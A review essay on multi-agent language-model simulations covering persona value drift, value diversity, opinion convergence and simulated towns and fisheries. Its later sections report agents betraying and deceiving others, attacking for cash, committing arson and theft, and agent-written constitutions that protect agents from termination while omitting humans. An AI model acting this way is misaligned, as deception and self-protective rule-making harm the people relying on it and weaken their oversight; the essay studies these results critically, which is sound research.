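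For models from 2026, the evidence is better for single agents than for groups. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning changed 1 per cent of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. In all five families, it changed the ethical framework the model named more often than it changed the verdict. These results are some reason to doubt that extra deliberation alone would shift recent models' verdicts much, but they do not show what happens when another agent argues back.

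### Agents with the values of survey respondents

The debaters discussed so far had whatever values their models learned in training. Researchers who simulate a society usually want agents to represent particular people. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether agents do this. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey and classified each as low, medium or high on the survey's two axes, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. Each persona also included details such as age, country, religion and job, along with a randomly chosen communication style.

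The agents then held 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers, the retirement age and AI in recruitment. Each conversation was a private exchange between two members of an online group for people in similar occupations. Before each reply, an agent had to work out what its partner valued and consider whether to persuade the partner of its own view. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the agent's memory. Each agent took part in about six conversations on average.

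Atif and colleagues distinguish between instantiation (whether an agent expresses its assigned values at the outset) and retention (whether it keeps expressing them). A model judge read each agent's first two conversations and placed the agent on both axes. Under the strict standard, an agent counted as faithful only if it clearly leaned in the direction assigned in its profile. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position. To measure drift, the judge compared the agent's position in the first two conversations with its position over its whole history.

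| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Later drift, strict | Later drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict standard, more than half of the agents never expressed the values they were supposed to have, but few changed after that. Drift may be somewhat higher than these figures, because the whole history includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of an average agent's total. The percentages are also uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators.

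A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of unfaithfulness. It multiplied the odds by 5.0 for GPT-4o and by about 3.3 for the other two models. A factor of 5.0 would raise a 50 per cent chance of being unfaithful to 83 per cent. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade activates general habits of argument from training, which then compete with the persona. A simpler possibility is that the agents, which had to infer their partner's values, appealed to those values because doing so is persuasive. That could make them look as if they held the values themselves.

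The researchers also removed every demographic detail and gave 82 agents only their value profiles. Strict faithfulness was now 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini, but only 39 per cent for Gemma. This suggests that details such as nationality and religion can trigger a stereotype that overrides the assigned values. However, the 82 agents covered all combinations of values evenly, while the full set followed the survey, so some of the improvement may come from the different mix of profiles. Running the same 82 agents with their demographic details would separate the two effects.

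### How a group can change when few agents drift

The share of agents with moderate values on both axes fell from 19.8 per cent in the assigned profiles to 13.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 7.7 per cent for Gemini and 6.6 per cent for Gemma in the final assessment. The share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3 per cent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 per cent respectively. Some combinations of values that were rare in the survey sample also became more common.

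These changes can occur alongside such low drift because the two measurements have different starting points. Suppose 20 of 100 agents receive a moderate profile, but 12 of them talk like people who put economic security first, from their first conversations through every later one. None of the 12 has drifted, because each still sounds as it did at the start, but the group has eight moderates instead of the 20 the researchers intended.

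The published figures show that most of the loss must have happened this way. With Gemma, the share of moderates fell by 13.2 percentage points, while only 6.4 per cent of all agents drifted. Even if all of those agents had started out moderate, they would account for less than half of the fall. For Gemini, drift could explain at most about a third of the fall.

It is less certain that the models caused the shift towards survival values. Many of the topics concerned pay, prices, benefits and pensions, and almost anyone who discusses these will talk about economic security. A judge that saw only one person's side of such a conversation might also rate a moderate person as survival-oriented. Atif and colleagues compared the style of the simulated conversations with that of human ones, but did not have the original survey respondents discuss these topics.

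Agents whose values drift little are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. Researchers who use agents in place of a population therefore need to check whether the values agents express in their first conversations match their assigned profiles before interpreting anything that happens later.

### Measuring the range of values in a group

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured how much agents differ from each other, whereas Atif and colleagues compared agents with their own profiles. They told each agent to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as a respondent from a particular country, following that country's typical cultural values. The study covered 19 countries and 18 models, but its main experiments used five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

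For two agents with answers $x$ and $y$, the difference is

$$\text{Div}(x,y) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two agents' answers to question $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on that question. The distance is 0 if the agents give identical answers and 1 if they are at opposite ends of every scale. Value diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, which the researchers report on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure alignment, they calculate the same kind of distance between each agent's answers and the most common human answers in its country, then subtract it from 1.

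The most common answers in the five countries had a diversity of 44.1. When all five agents ran on the same model, none of the 18 models reached this level. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest at 36.1, and Qwen2.5-32B scored lowest at 20.4. Newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.4.

Some of the measured diversity is noise, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Even when all five agents were told to answer as Chinese respondents, the scores ranged from 4.6 to 15.2 across nine models. This suggests that the real gap is even larger. But the human figure may be too high. If 51 per cent of people in one country choose 1 and 49 per cent choose 4, and another country has the reverse split, the most common answers differ by three points although the populations are almost identical. The figure also leaves out differences within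 each country.

Across the 18 models, diversity and alignment had a correlation of only −0.12. With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, but there is a simple reason not to expect a close relationship. Suppose two agents each represent a different country, and the typical answer to a question with options from 1 to 5 is 2 in one country and 4 in the other.

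| The two agents' answers | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 75 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 75 | 50 |
| 1 and 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 and 4 (the human answers) | 100 | 50 |

In the first three rows, each agent is one point away from its country's answer. Alignment measures the size of these errors but not their direction. Diversity falls when the agents err towards each other and rises when they err away from each other. Only perfect alignment guarantees the human level of diversity. In the third row, the two agents differ twice as much as the countries do, so more diversity is not always better.

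Xu and colleagues calculated the results for all of the nearly 1.9 million ways to assign 18 models to five agents. The best combination improved on the most diverse single model by only 1.65 points. Adding more countries did not help, as the gap to the human figure widened as the number of agents grew.

To see how diversity might affect a decision, the researchers had agents vote on public projects. Each agent chose four out of 13, including a green energy programme, a religious heritage festival and a network of security cameras, and repeated its vote 20 times. The group with the least diverse combination of countries concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread them much more widely.

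This result is expected, because the researchers picked the groups for their survey answers and then based the projects on the same survey's themes. The groups also represented different countries, so Xu and colleagues do not claim that diversity caused the difference. The case shows how a narrow range of values might affect a budget, but the agents did not discuss their votes, so it isn't evidence that discussion narrows budgets.

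### How much diversity discussion removes

A group can lose diversity during a discussion even if its members do not influence each other, because each agent may drift towards its model's usual opinion. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated this drift from the effect of influence in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They gave 25 agents different roles and opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, with equal numbers on each side. Every agent wrote an opening statement, and the researchers then ran the remaining nine rounds in two versions, both starting from those statements. Agents read one another's latest messages in the group version and only their own in the solo version.

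A separate model scored each message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). Diversity here means the variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the group's mean. Solo agents lost 44 per cent of their variance on average. Groups lost 86 per cent when all agents could read one another's messages, and 70 and 82 per cent on two sparser networks. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the same agents alone.

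Nearly all of the solo agents' loss of variance came between the first and second rounds, and their opinions became more moderate. Only the first prompt told agents how strongly to word their opinion, which may explain much of this drop. The groups kept losing variance after the second round, and their opinions became more extreme. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents held the same position at the far end of the scale. The agents had not simply averaged their opening positions, which would have produced a neutral group.

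These models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in stronger ones. But the experiment is good evidence that interaction itself can remove diversity, because the solo and group versions began with identical statements.

The timing of the loss in Fadel and colleagues' groups may help explain why Atif and colleagues saw so little drift. About two thirds of the total loss had already happened by the second round, so measuring from that round onward would have left out that early loss. The settings also differ in that Atif and colleagues' agents talked to one partner at a time, while a fully connected agent in Fadel and colleagues' groups read 24 opinions at once.

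Xu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They showed each agent the other four agents' answers to the same question, then let it answer again. Diversity fell for all six models they tested, by 1.27 points on average, and did not recover over further rounds. This was a mild form of discussion, since the agents saw no arguments for the answers. The drop was also small compared with the existing gap of at least eight points between the models and the human figure.

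In the largest of these experiments with recent models, diversity did not fall. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) ran 1,980 sessions with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to discuss a policy. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In surveys before and after the discussion, agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policies, as the citizens had done. A third of the sessions had no discussion between the two surveys.

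The average distance between two citizens' answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6 during an assembly. The distance between two agents' answers started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and rose to about 6.8 or 6.9. In groups that mixed model families, it started at around 9.5 and also rose slightly.

This conflicts with the other findings less than it might seem to. In most of the groups, all five agents ran on the same model, with the same instructions and the temperature at zero, so they disagreed little to begin with and almost any change would move them apart. Fadel and colleagues' agents started with opposite opinions and had much more room to converge. Discussion seems to reduce variety most in groups that developers have deliberately made varied, which are also the groups they are most likely to want to keep varied.

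### When models agree with each other but not with people

Agreement among agents does not confirm their verdict, even if they run on models from different companies, because such models can share a view of morality that people do not. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that models and human annotators chose for their moral judgements. The leading models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the annotators, and more than the annotators agreed among themselves. When models and annotators chose which duties applied to a case, the overlap between their choices was only 0.235, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. They often gave different reasons even when they reached the same verdict.

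The Reddit debates have a similar limitation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose disputes that divided human readers, so a unanimous verdict from three models can match only some of those readers. Such a verdict would be misleading if the models were meant to represent all of them.

Improving the alignment of individual agents does not necessarily preserve the diversity of the group. In Xu and colleagues' study, most agents moved slightly closer to the typical answers of their own countries when they saw each other's answers, but the group as a whole became less diverse. A developer who checked each agent separately would have recorded a small improvement and missed the loss of diversity.

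High scores for discussion quality can be misleading too. Flechtner scored the agents' conversations for respect, justification and engagement with other views, and they averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for a human assembly. He also measured whether participants who shared the same concerns supported the same policies, a sign that a group understands what its disagreements are about. Discussion raised this measure by about 0.03 for agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 for citizens. The agents did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a local bridge, and got worse on some ethically contested ones, such as a policy on begging.

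To test whether the agents had only lacked different starting points, Flechtner sorted citizens' survey answers into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into a persona. The average distance between agents rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, perhaps because each persona described what set its cluster apart, which exaggerated the differences. The discussions still did not help agents connect their concerns to policies. The agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered, but their policy rankings moved no closer together. The citizens had moved closer together on both, and more on the policies. This pilot had only 60 sessions on three topics, so the pattern needs confirmation in a larger experiment.

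## How the mix of values in a community changes what it does

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang and colleagues studied values with material consequences, whereas the debating agents' values affected only what they wrote. The researchers built a simulated town called CIVA (Community of Interactive and Value-influenced Agents), whose residents can share money, kill one another or starve. They changed one value at a time and tracked how many residents were alive.

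### A town with too little to go round

Each community started with three factories and 25 residents, all running GPT-4o. A resident began with 7 to 9 units of cash and spent about one unit a day to stay alive, so its savings would last about a week. The software removed any resident that could not pay.

Residents remembered the last three days. Each day, they exchanged short messages with their neighbours. A resident could then keep or change its workplace, explore, do nothing, or pay to create a new resident that would later send back part of its wages. It could also give cash to another resident, attack another resident, or propose that its factory take over another factory.

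A factory's efficiency depends on its number of workers, $n$:

$$E(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-q)}}$$

Here $q = 6$ is the number of workers at which the factory produces half its capacity. The factory's output is its capacity multiplied by $E(n)$, and the workers share the output equally. For example, a factory with a capacity of 10 and eight workers runs at about 65 per cent efficiency and produces 6.5 units. Each worker gets 0.81 units, which is less than it needs for the day.

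| Workers in a factory with a capacity of 10 | Total output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues intended this rule to make residents gather in groups neither too small nor too large. With these settings, however, each extra worker lowers everyone's pay, so a resident earns most by working alone.

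The town is designed so that resources are scarce. Its three factories have a combined capacity of 25, but efficiency never reaches 100 per cent, so 25 residents can never earn the 25 units they need each day. Three factories of equal capacity could support only about five residents in the long run, whereas the town could support 24 if the residents merged the factories into one.

The rules also make violence low-risk for the attacker. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of success if both residents have the same amount of cash, and an 88 per cent chance if the attacker has two units more. A successful attacker kills its victim and takes all the victim's cash, and there is no penalty for failing. Attacking an equally rich neighbour who has 8 units therefore yields 4 units on average, enough for four days.

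### Adding and rejecting a value

Zhang and colleagues changed a value by adding a few sentences to the residents' prompts. For benevolence, they wrote one prompt telling residents to care for the people close to them and another telling them to act "with indifference toward others' needs, focusing on your own advantage". The second kind of prompt often adds an opposing value, although the researchers describe it as removing one. For example, residents who reject security "embrace uncertainty, unpredictability, and even chaos".

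The researchers tested the prompts outside the town with two questionnaires, and the target value always moved in the intended direction. This is weak evidence of a change in values, because a model told to reject benevolence will probably give answers that reject it. Only about half of the compatible and conflicting values on Schwartz's circle moved as his theory predicts. That is roughly what chance would produce, though the researchers treat it as a good result.

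The main outcome measure is the average population relative to the starting population:

$$\text{Survival} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N_t}{N_0}$$

$N_0$ is the starting population, $N_t$ the population on day $t$, and $T$ the number of days. A town that has 25 residents for the first half of the run and 10 for the second half scores 0.7. New residents count too, so the score can exceed 1.

### Which values the population depends on

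Zhang and colleagues call a value structurally critical if changing it across the population alters the community's long-term course, for instance from stability to collapse. The table shows the main results when every resident received the same prompt, along with GPT-4o's scores on one of the questionnaires, which is scored from 1 to 6.

| Value | Score with no value prompt | Score when told to hold it | Score when told to reject it | Main effect on the population |
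|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | Collapses quickly if residents reject it |
| Security | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | Collapses quickly if residents reject it |
| Power | 3.2 | 6.0 | 1.1 | Stays low if residents hold it |
| Stimulation | 4.3 | 6.0 | 1.1 | Stays low if residents hold it |
| Tradition | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.1 | Booms briefly, then levels off, if residents reject it |
| Conformity | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | Hardly changes either way |

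GPT-4o already scores high on benevolence, so prompting it to hold that value changes its score little, while prompting it to reject the value changes the score a lot. The size of the change doesn't fully explain the effect on the community, because the rejection prompts lowered conformity and security by about the same amount, yet only the drop in security led to collapse.

In the published examples, residents who valued tradition kept to their existing ties and were slow to accept newcomers. Those who rejected tradition formed new partnerships more readily, and one of them thought its factory could become "a platform for reform". Mergers may also have contributed to the boom, since they can greatly increase the number of residents the factories support.

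Rejecting power also caused problems. In one example, residents defended equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand, and the population kept declining.

The researchers measured how close a community was to collapse by starting simulations with 3 to 33 residents and estimating a stable and an unstable balance point, like those in De Marzo and colleagues' model of majority pressure. Below the unstable point, the population tends to shrink further. The distance between the two points is roughly how many residents a stable community can lose before it is likely to collapse. This distance was 19.0 with no value prompts, 21.4 when about half the residents rejected tradition, 11.2 when half rejected power, and 5.4 when half rejected benevolence.

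### How many residents it takes

The researchers also varied how common a value was by giving the value prompt to only some residents. According to the main text, survival changed abruptly when about 25 per cent of residents rejected benevolence, and when about 75 per cent pursued power. According to the appendix, however, the change for benevolence came at closer to 50 per cent, and survival was already near zero when half the residents pursued power.

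The results suggest that survival can change sharply as a value becomes more common, but these thresholds are very uncertain. The runs started with 15 residents, and the researchers tested prevalence only in steps of 25 percentage points, with three simulations at each level.

The attack rule may explain how a minority could do so much damage. A resident with 8 units has an even chance of killing another with 8. If it succeeds, it has 16 units and is almost certain to win its next attack on a resident with 8. A few successful attackers could therefore become very hard to stop.

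The effect of a minority can also depend on its position in the group. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) includes a pilot test that placed a single disagreeable agent in each of three team positions. Disagreeableness is a personality trait rather than a value, but the test shows how position can matter when the share of such agents stays the same. In research tasks, GPT-4o teams reached an average of 10.5 milestones without the disagreeable agent, 9.7 with it in the lead and 4.2 with it in second place. Across three models and two kinds of task, teams with a disagreeable leader always did better than all-disagreeable teams. Teams with the disagreeable agent in another position did worse than all-disagreeable teams in 5 of 12 cases.

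### Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to count seven kinds of behaviour between residents in three-day windows of the logs. They checked 30 windows by hand and found no labelling errors.

The frequencies of betrayal and deception each had a correlation of 0.87 with the prompt to value power, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the prompt to reject power, the correlations were −0.87 for betrayal and −0.97 for deception. So both behaviours became more frequent as power-seeking values spread, but the correlations do not measure how common they were. The correlation could be the same whether deception rose from 1 to 3 per cent of actions or from 10 to 60 per cent.

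One resident that valued power invited a neighbour to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third resident, then attacked the neighbour instead. In a town without benevolence, a resident gave an ally cash to strengthen their relationship and later attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business." The researchers distinguish power-seeking from self-preservation, where an agent acts to avoid an immediate danger such as starvation. One resident worried about running out of cash attacked another after estimating a 48 per cent chance of success.

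Some of the other results are less intuitive. Benevolence correlated with more flattery of powerful residents (0.79), and power correlated with more cooperation (0.67). GPT-5 was instructed to count a proposal for a joint attack as cooperation, which may explain part of the link with power. It also means that more cooperation is not necessarily good for the town.

The prompts encouraged some of these behaviours, although Zhang and colleagues write that all of them emerged autonomously. Every resident read that more cash would help it defeat others in attacks and that it must not act out of character. The instructions for writing messages included an example request to join an attack and a note that the information in a message could be true or false, so the residents did not have to think of violence or lying themselves. The experiments still show that value prompts affect how readily agents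 use such options, which matters for anyone who gives agents similar choices.

The researchers saw similar patterns when they repeated the main experiments with Mistral Medium. A town of 100 GPT-4o residents also grew with benevolence and declined without it. They caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers did not test any of the strongest recent models in the town.

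### The same values with more to eat

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes values such as benevolence more important for survival. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied both values and resources, so comparing the two studies can help show how far Zhang and colleagues' results depend on scarcity. In this experiment, groups of agents shared a lake of fish. Altruistic agents started with norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with norms such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The agents could punish each other, learn from others' results and vote on a shared norm.

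The stock of fish grew by

$$rR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right)$$

where $R$ is the stock left after fishing, $K$ is the most the lake can hold, and $r$ is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, at $rK/4$. The harsh lake, with $r = 0.2$, could therefore replace at most 5 per cent of its capacity per round, and the rich lake, with $r = 0.6$, could replace 15 per cent. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

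In the harsh lake, altruistic groups running Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer than selfish ones. Groups running smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting values. In the rich lake, groups running smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved even though fish were plentiful.

In this game, the choice of model affected how long a group survived more than its starting values did. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists accounted for 2 per cent. Groups running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting norms, and DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit.

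Agents with plenty of resources may also benefit more from governing themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write laws for a fishery as short computer programs. The agents voted on each law, and the software enforced those that passed. Each agent needed seven fish per round, or 35 for the group. In the abundant version, the group could take 50 fish per round without depleting the stock. In the harshest version, this limit fell to 28, enough for only four agents.

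The study covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the abundant fishery, the power to make laws raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5 to 75.0 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest fishery, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 per cent. Agents there often proposed laws to expel a member so that the rest could eat, but usually voted them down.

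### Communities that write their own rules

In CIVA, every resident with a given value had the same prompt. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a less direct method in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* to study whether communities benefit from a mix of values. They created 84 ethical dilemmas, such as a conflict between honesty and loyalty. A language model wrote stories in which a character faced one of these dilemmas and acted on a particular value. A second model removed unconvincing stories. The agents then reflected on the rest and described the values they drew from them.

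Some agents had one main value, and others had two that are adjacent on Schwartz's circle. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, in communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents. Each community had agents with similar values, a balanced mix of values, or no assigned values.

The agents spent 25 rounds inviting one another to private conversations on any topic. The researchers then asked them to create a constitution. Each agent proposed two rules and could comment on the others' proposals, but there was no full vote. The result was a list of suggestions that the agents never had to follow.

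Agents with two values proposed 20 to 30 per cent more high-quality rules than those with one. They also formed more links between groups of like-minded agents, whereas agents with a single value tended to stay in separate clusters. Communities with a balanced mix of values scored higher than uniform ones on a combined measure of conversation and rule quality, and communities without assigned values scored lowest.

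The rules became somewhat more varied when agents were assigned values. Huang and colleagues classified the best-rated rules by political philosophy. In communities without assigned values, nearly 90 per cent were Rousseauian, which stress inclusion and social harmony. With assigned values, this share fell to 80.3 per cent, and 15.7 per cent were Lockean, which place more emphasis on individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to favour Hobbesian rules, which stress hierarchy and order.

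It is unclear how much of the improvement came from diversity. The paper does not explain how rule quality was scored, and agents with assigned values had richer descriptions to draw on than those without. Xu and colleagues found that discussion can reduce diversity, so some of the original differences may have disappeared before the agents proposed any rules.

The results show diminishing returns from adding agents and from making their values more diverse. Going from 4 to 10 agents helped more than going from 10 to 30, and moving from uniform to moderately diverse values helped more than moving from moderate to full diversity. According to the abstract, extreme diversity makes communities unstable, but the results include no measurement of instability. There may be a level at which diversity becomes harmful, but the results don't show one.

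Different models also write different constitutions when they play the same characters. In Ricaud and Galushko's *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six model families each played every member of an assembly debating a constitution for a community of AI agents. The members included an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a communitarian. The 40 sessions produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total. All of them prohibited "digital slavery", and most protected agents from arbitrary termination and guaranteed them some computing power. The families otherwise had different priorities. Z-AI's models devoted half of their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-OSS.

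The characters sometimes lost their distinct positions or became too eager to agree, so an assembly could be less diverse than the characters it started with. The agents also did not include provisions about humans when the task did not mention humans. A constitution can therefore resemble human law, with rights and fair procedures, and still protect only the agents who wrote it. This would be a serious gap if the agents' decisions affected people. It is one reason to specify whose interests count before asking agents to write rules or having a program search for the rules that work best.

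### What survival leaves out

All of the values in these experiments came from text in the agents' prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that such instructions produce temporary tendencies and may also change values other than the intended one. Values that a model learned in training might be more stable under pressure, or might conflict with the prompt.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would expel them from the fishery, they approved it between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on a single sentence in the prompt. In another test, a law to expel an agent passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named who would have to leave immediately, but 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later. Agents voted differently on similar outcomes, so their votes are a poor guide to a stable set of values.

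Survival is also a narrow standard for judging a community. In CIVA, a town where residents kill ten neighbours and immediately create ten newcomers scores the same as one where nobody dies. Tradition looks worse by this measure than by others. When more residents valued tradition, the population grew slightly less, but the cooperation score rose from 0.9 to 1.0 and the wealth equality score rose from 0.5 to 0.7. People could reasonably prefer a smaller town that shared its wealth more evenly.

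A value that helps a group survive is not necessarily a good one. In Rehm's harshest fishery, only 2.5 per cent of groups avoided starvation. When the agents could reason at greater length before they proposed laws and voted, this rose to 27.5 per cent, or 11 groups out of 40, but all 11 survived by removing members. Giving each group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start produced the same increase, and 10 of the 11 groups that survived with the reserve kept all five members.

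## How rules hold or fail in long-running simulated towns

In CIVA, Zhang and colleagues wrote the residents' values into the prompts, and Rehm's fishing groups lasted at most 12 rounds. Rules may work differently when agents live together for weeks and can choose each day whether to follow them.

In Project Sid (2024), an early attempt at a larger society, the start-up Altera placed agents in the video game Minecraft. According to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article, about a thousand agents took up different jobs, set up markets and developed the beginnings of a religion. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence World* that the run lasted only four hours, or 12 days of game time. Their own project, from the New York company Emergence AI, ran simulated towns for about two weeks and gave the residents both laws and the ability to break them.

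### Laws, credits and criminal tools

The researchers built five copies of one town, each with ten agents. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station, and it follows New York's real weather and news. Agents act by calling tools, which are commands that the software carries out. There are more than 120, and many work only in a particular place. For example, an agent must go to the town hall to vote. Three tools let agents commit crimes. An agent can punch another agent, steal up to ten credits from it, or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours.

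Each agent starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Every few days, the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of new credits.

Each agent has three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events and conversations kept by the software, a diary the agent writes, and a list of relationships showing whom it trusts and whom it has quarrelled with.

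The town's constitution begins with five articles, under which agents can amend it, must take part in votes, earn their standing through contributions that others can verify, stay responsible for their acts if they change identity, and receive credits for useful work. The bans on violence, theft and arson appear in the general prompt and in the descriptions of the criminal tools, not in these articles. A new law needs the support of 70 per cent of all agents. A separate model then carries out the decision, which can mean permanently removing a resident.

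The prompts also encouraged some of what they banned. Agents had a need called influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, though it also labeled physical violence criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator was supposed to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and the intelligence specialist's role description included the line "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

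### A resident's day

A day in the life of Lovely, whose role is to preserve the town's history and build traditions, could go as follows.

At the start of each turn, the software writes Lovely a new prompt with the time and weather, the other residents' locations and approximate wealth, and Lovely's own role, relationships, memories and needs. Lovely then calls one tool at a time and reads each result before choosing the next. The software discards anything Lovely writes outside a tool call.

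Lovely is low on energy, so it pays credits to recharge at home. It walks to the library to do research, which meets its need for knowledge. At the town hall, it reads a proposal to tax inactive agents and votes on it. It meets Kade, the town's risk researcher, and they talk about the tax.

In the afternoon, Lovely writes a blog post about a resident who has died. Blog posts restore influence, so a separate model rejects careless ones. Lovely saves one fact to its long-term memory, writes in its diary and ends its turn by recording a mood, such as "quietly content". At the end of the day, another model writes a town newspaper, which becomes part of the shared record.

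### What happened in the five towns

The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the last two columns come from the later paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers could check against the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
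|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 | 0 |

The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day. The Grok town's total in this table is much lower only because it ended sooner.

Crime also does not explain which towns died out. Agents in this simulation die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so punches cannot kill. All the Gemini agents survived constant crime, while the GPT-5 mini agents committed almost no crime and died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. In the Grok town, an agent called Mira told others it was dying and begged for one credit while holding about 15. It never recharged. The researchers counted this as deception, but it could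 also be incompetence, since an agent lying for gain would presumably have spent some credits on staying alive.

In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The voting rules may exaggerate the level of agreement. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes automatically once six others have voted for it. If voting closes at that point, up to three agents who oppose the proposal are left out of the count.

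The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. In all 18, an agent claimed to have no credits, and usually asked for one, when the records showed it had some. The deception count shows why a town shouldn't be judged by its crime count alone, but it is weak evidence that Claude agents were the least honest. The researchers counted a claim sent to five neighbours as five deceptions, and the Claude town lasted almost four times as long as the Grok town, which had about as many deceptions per day. A Gemini model searched for the deceptions, and it may have been more lenient with the Gemini town.

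### Whether the laws made a difference

The models' existing habits explain the difference in crime between the Claude and Gemini towns better than the towns' laws do. The Claude agents began passing laws on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public claims be testable, but their town had no crime before or after these laws. The Gemini agents added 12 articles to their constitution while crime kept rising.

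For the same reason, the peace in the Claude town may not have been a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that each town's general behaviour was consistent across runs, so there is no sign that the Claude town could have turned out differently. Ten copies of a model that avoids violence on its own would produce the same peace without influencing one another. None of the paper's 11 indicators counts complaints or penalties, so it is hard to tell whether residents ever had to enforce the rule against violence.

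One law does seem to have changed what agents did. The Claude agents made testable claims a public standard, which was meant to make public claims more reliable. Some agents then began to run experiments on the town, and this gave them a reason to spread false claims. In one experiment, Anvil asked Spark to publish a claim that both knew to be false so that they could measure how the others reacted. The researchers found 11 such messages and left them out of the count of 18, because the agents had declared the experiments and the town's own articles rewarded this kind of work.

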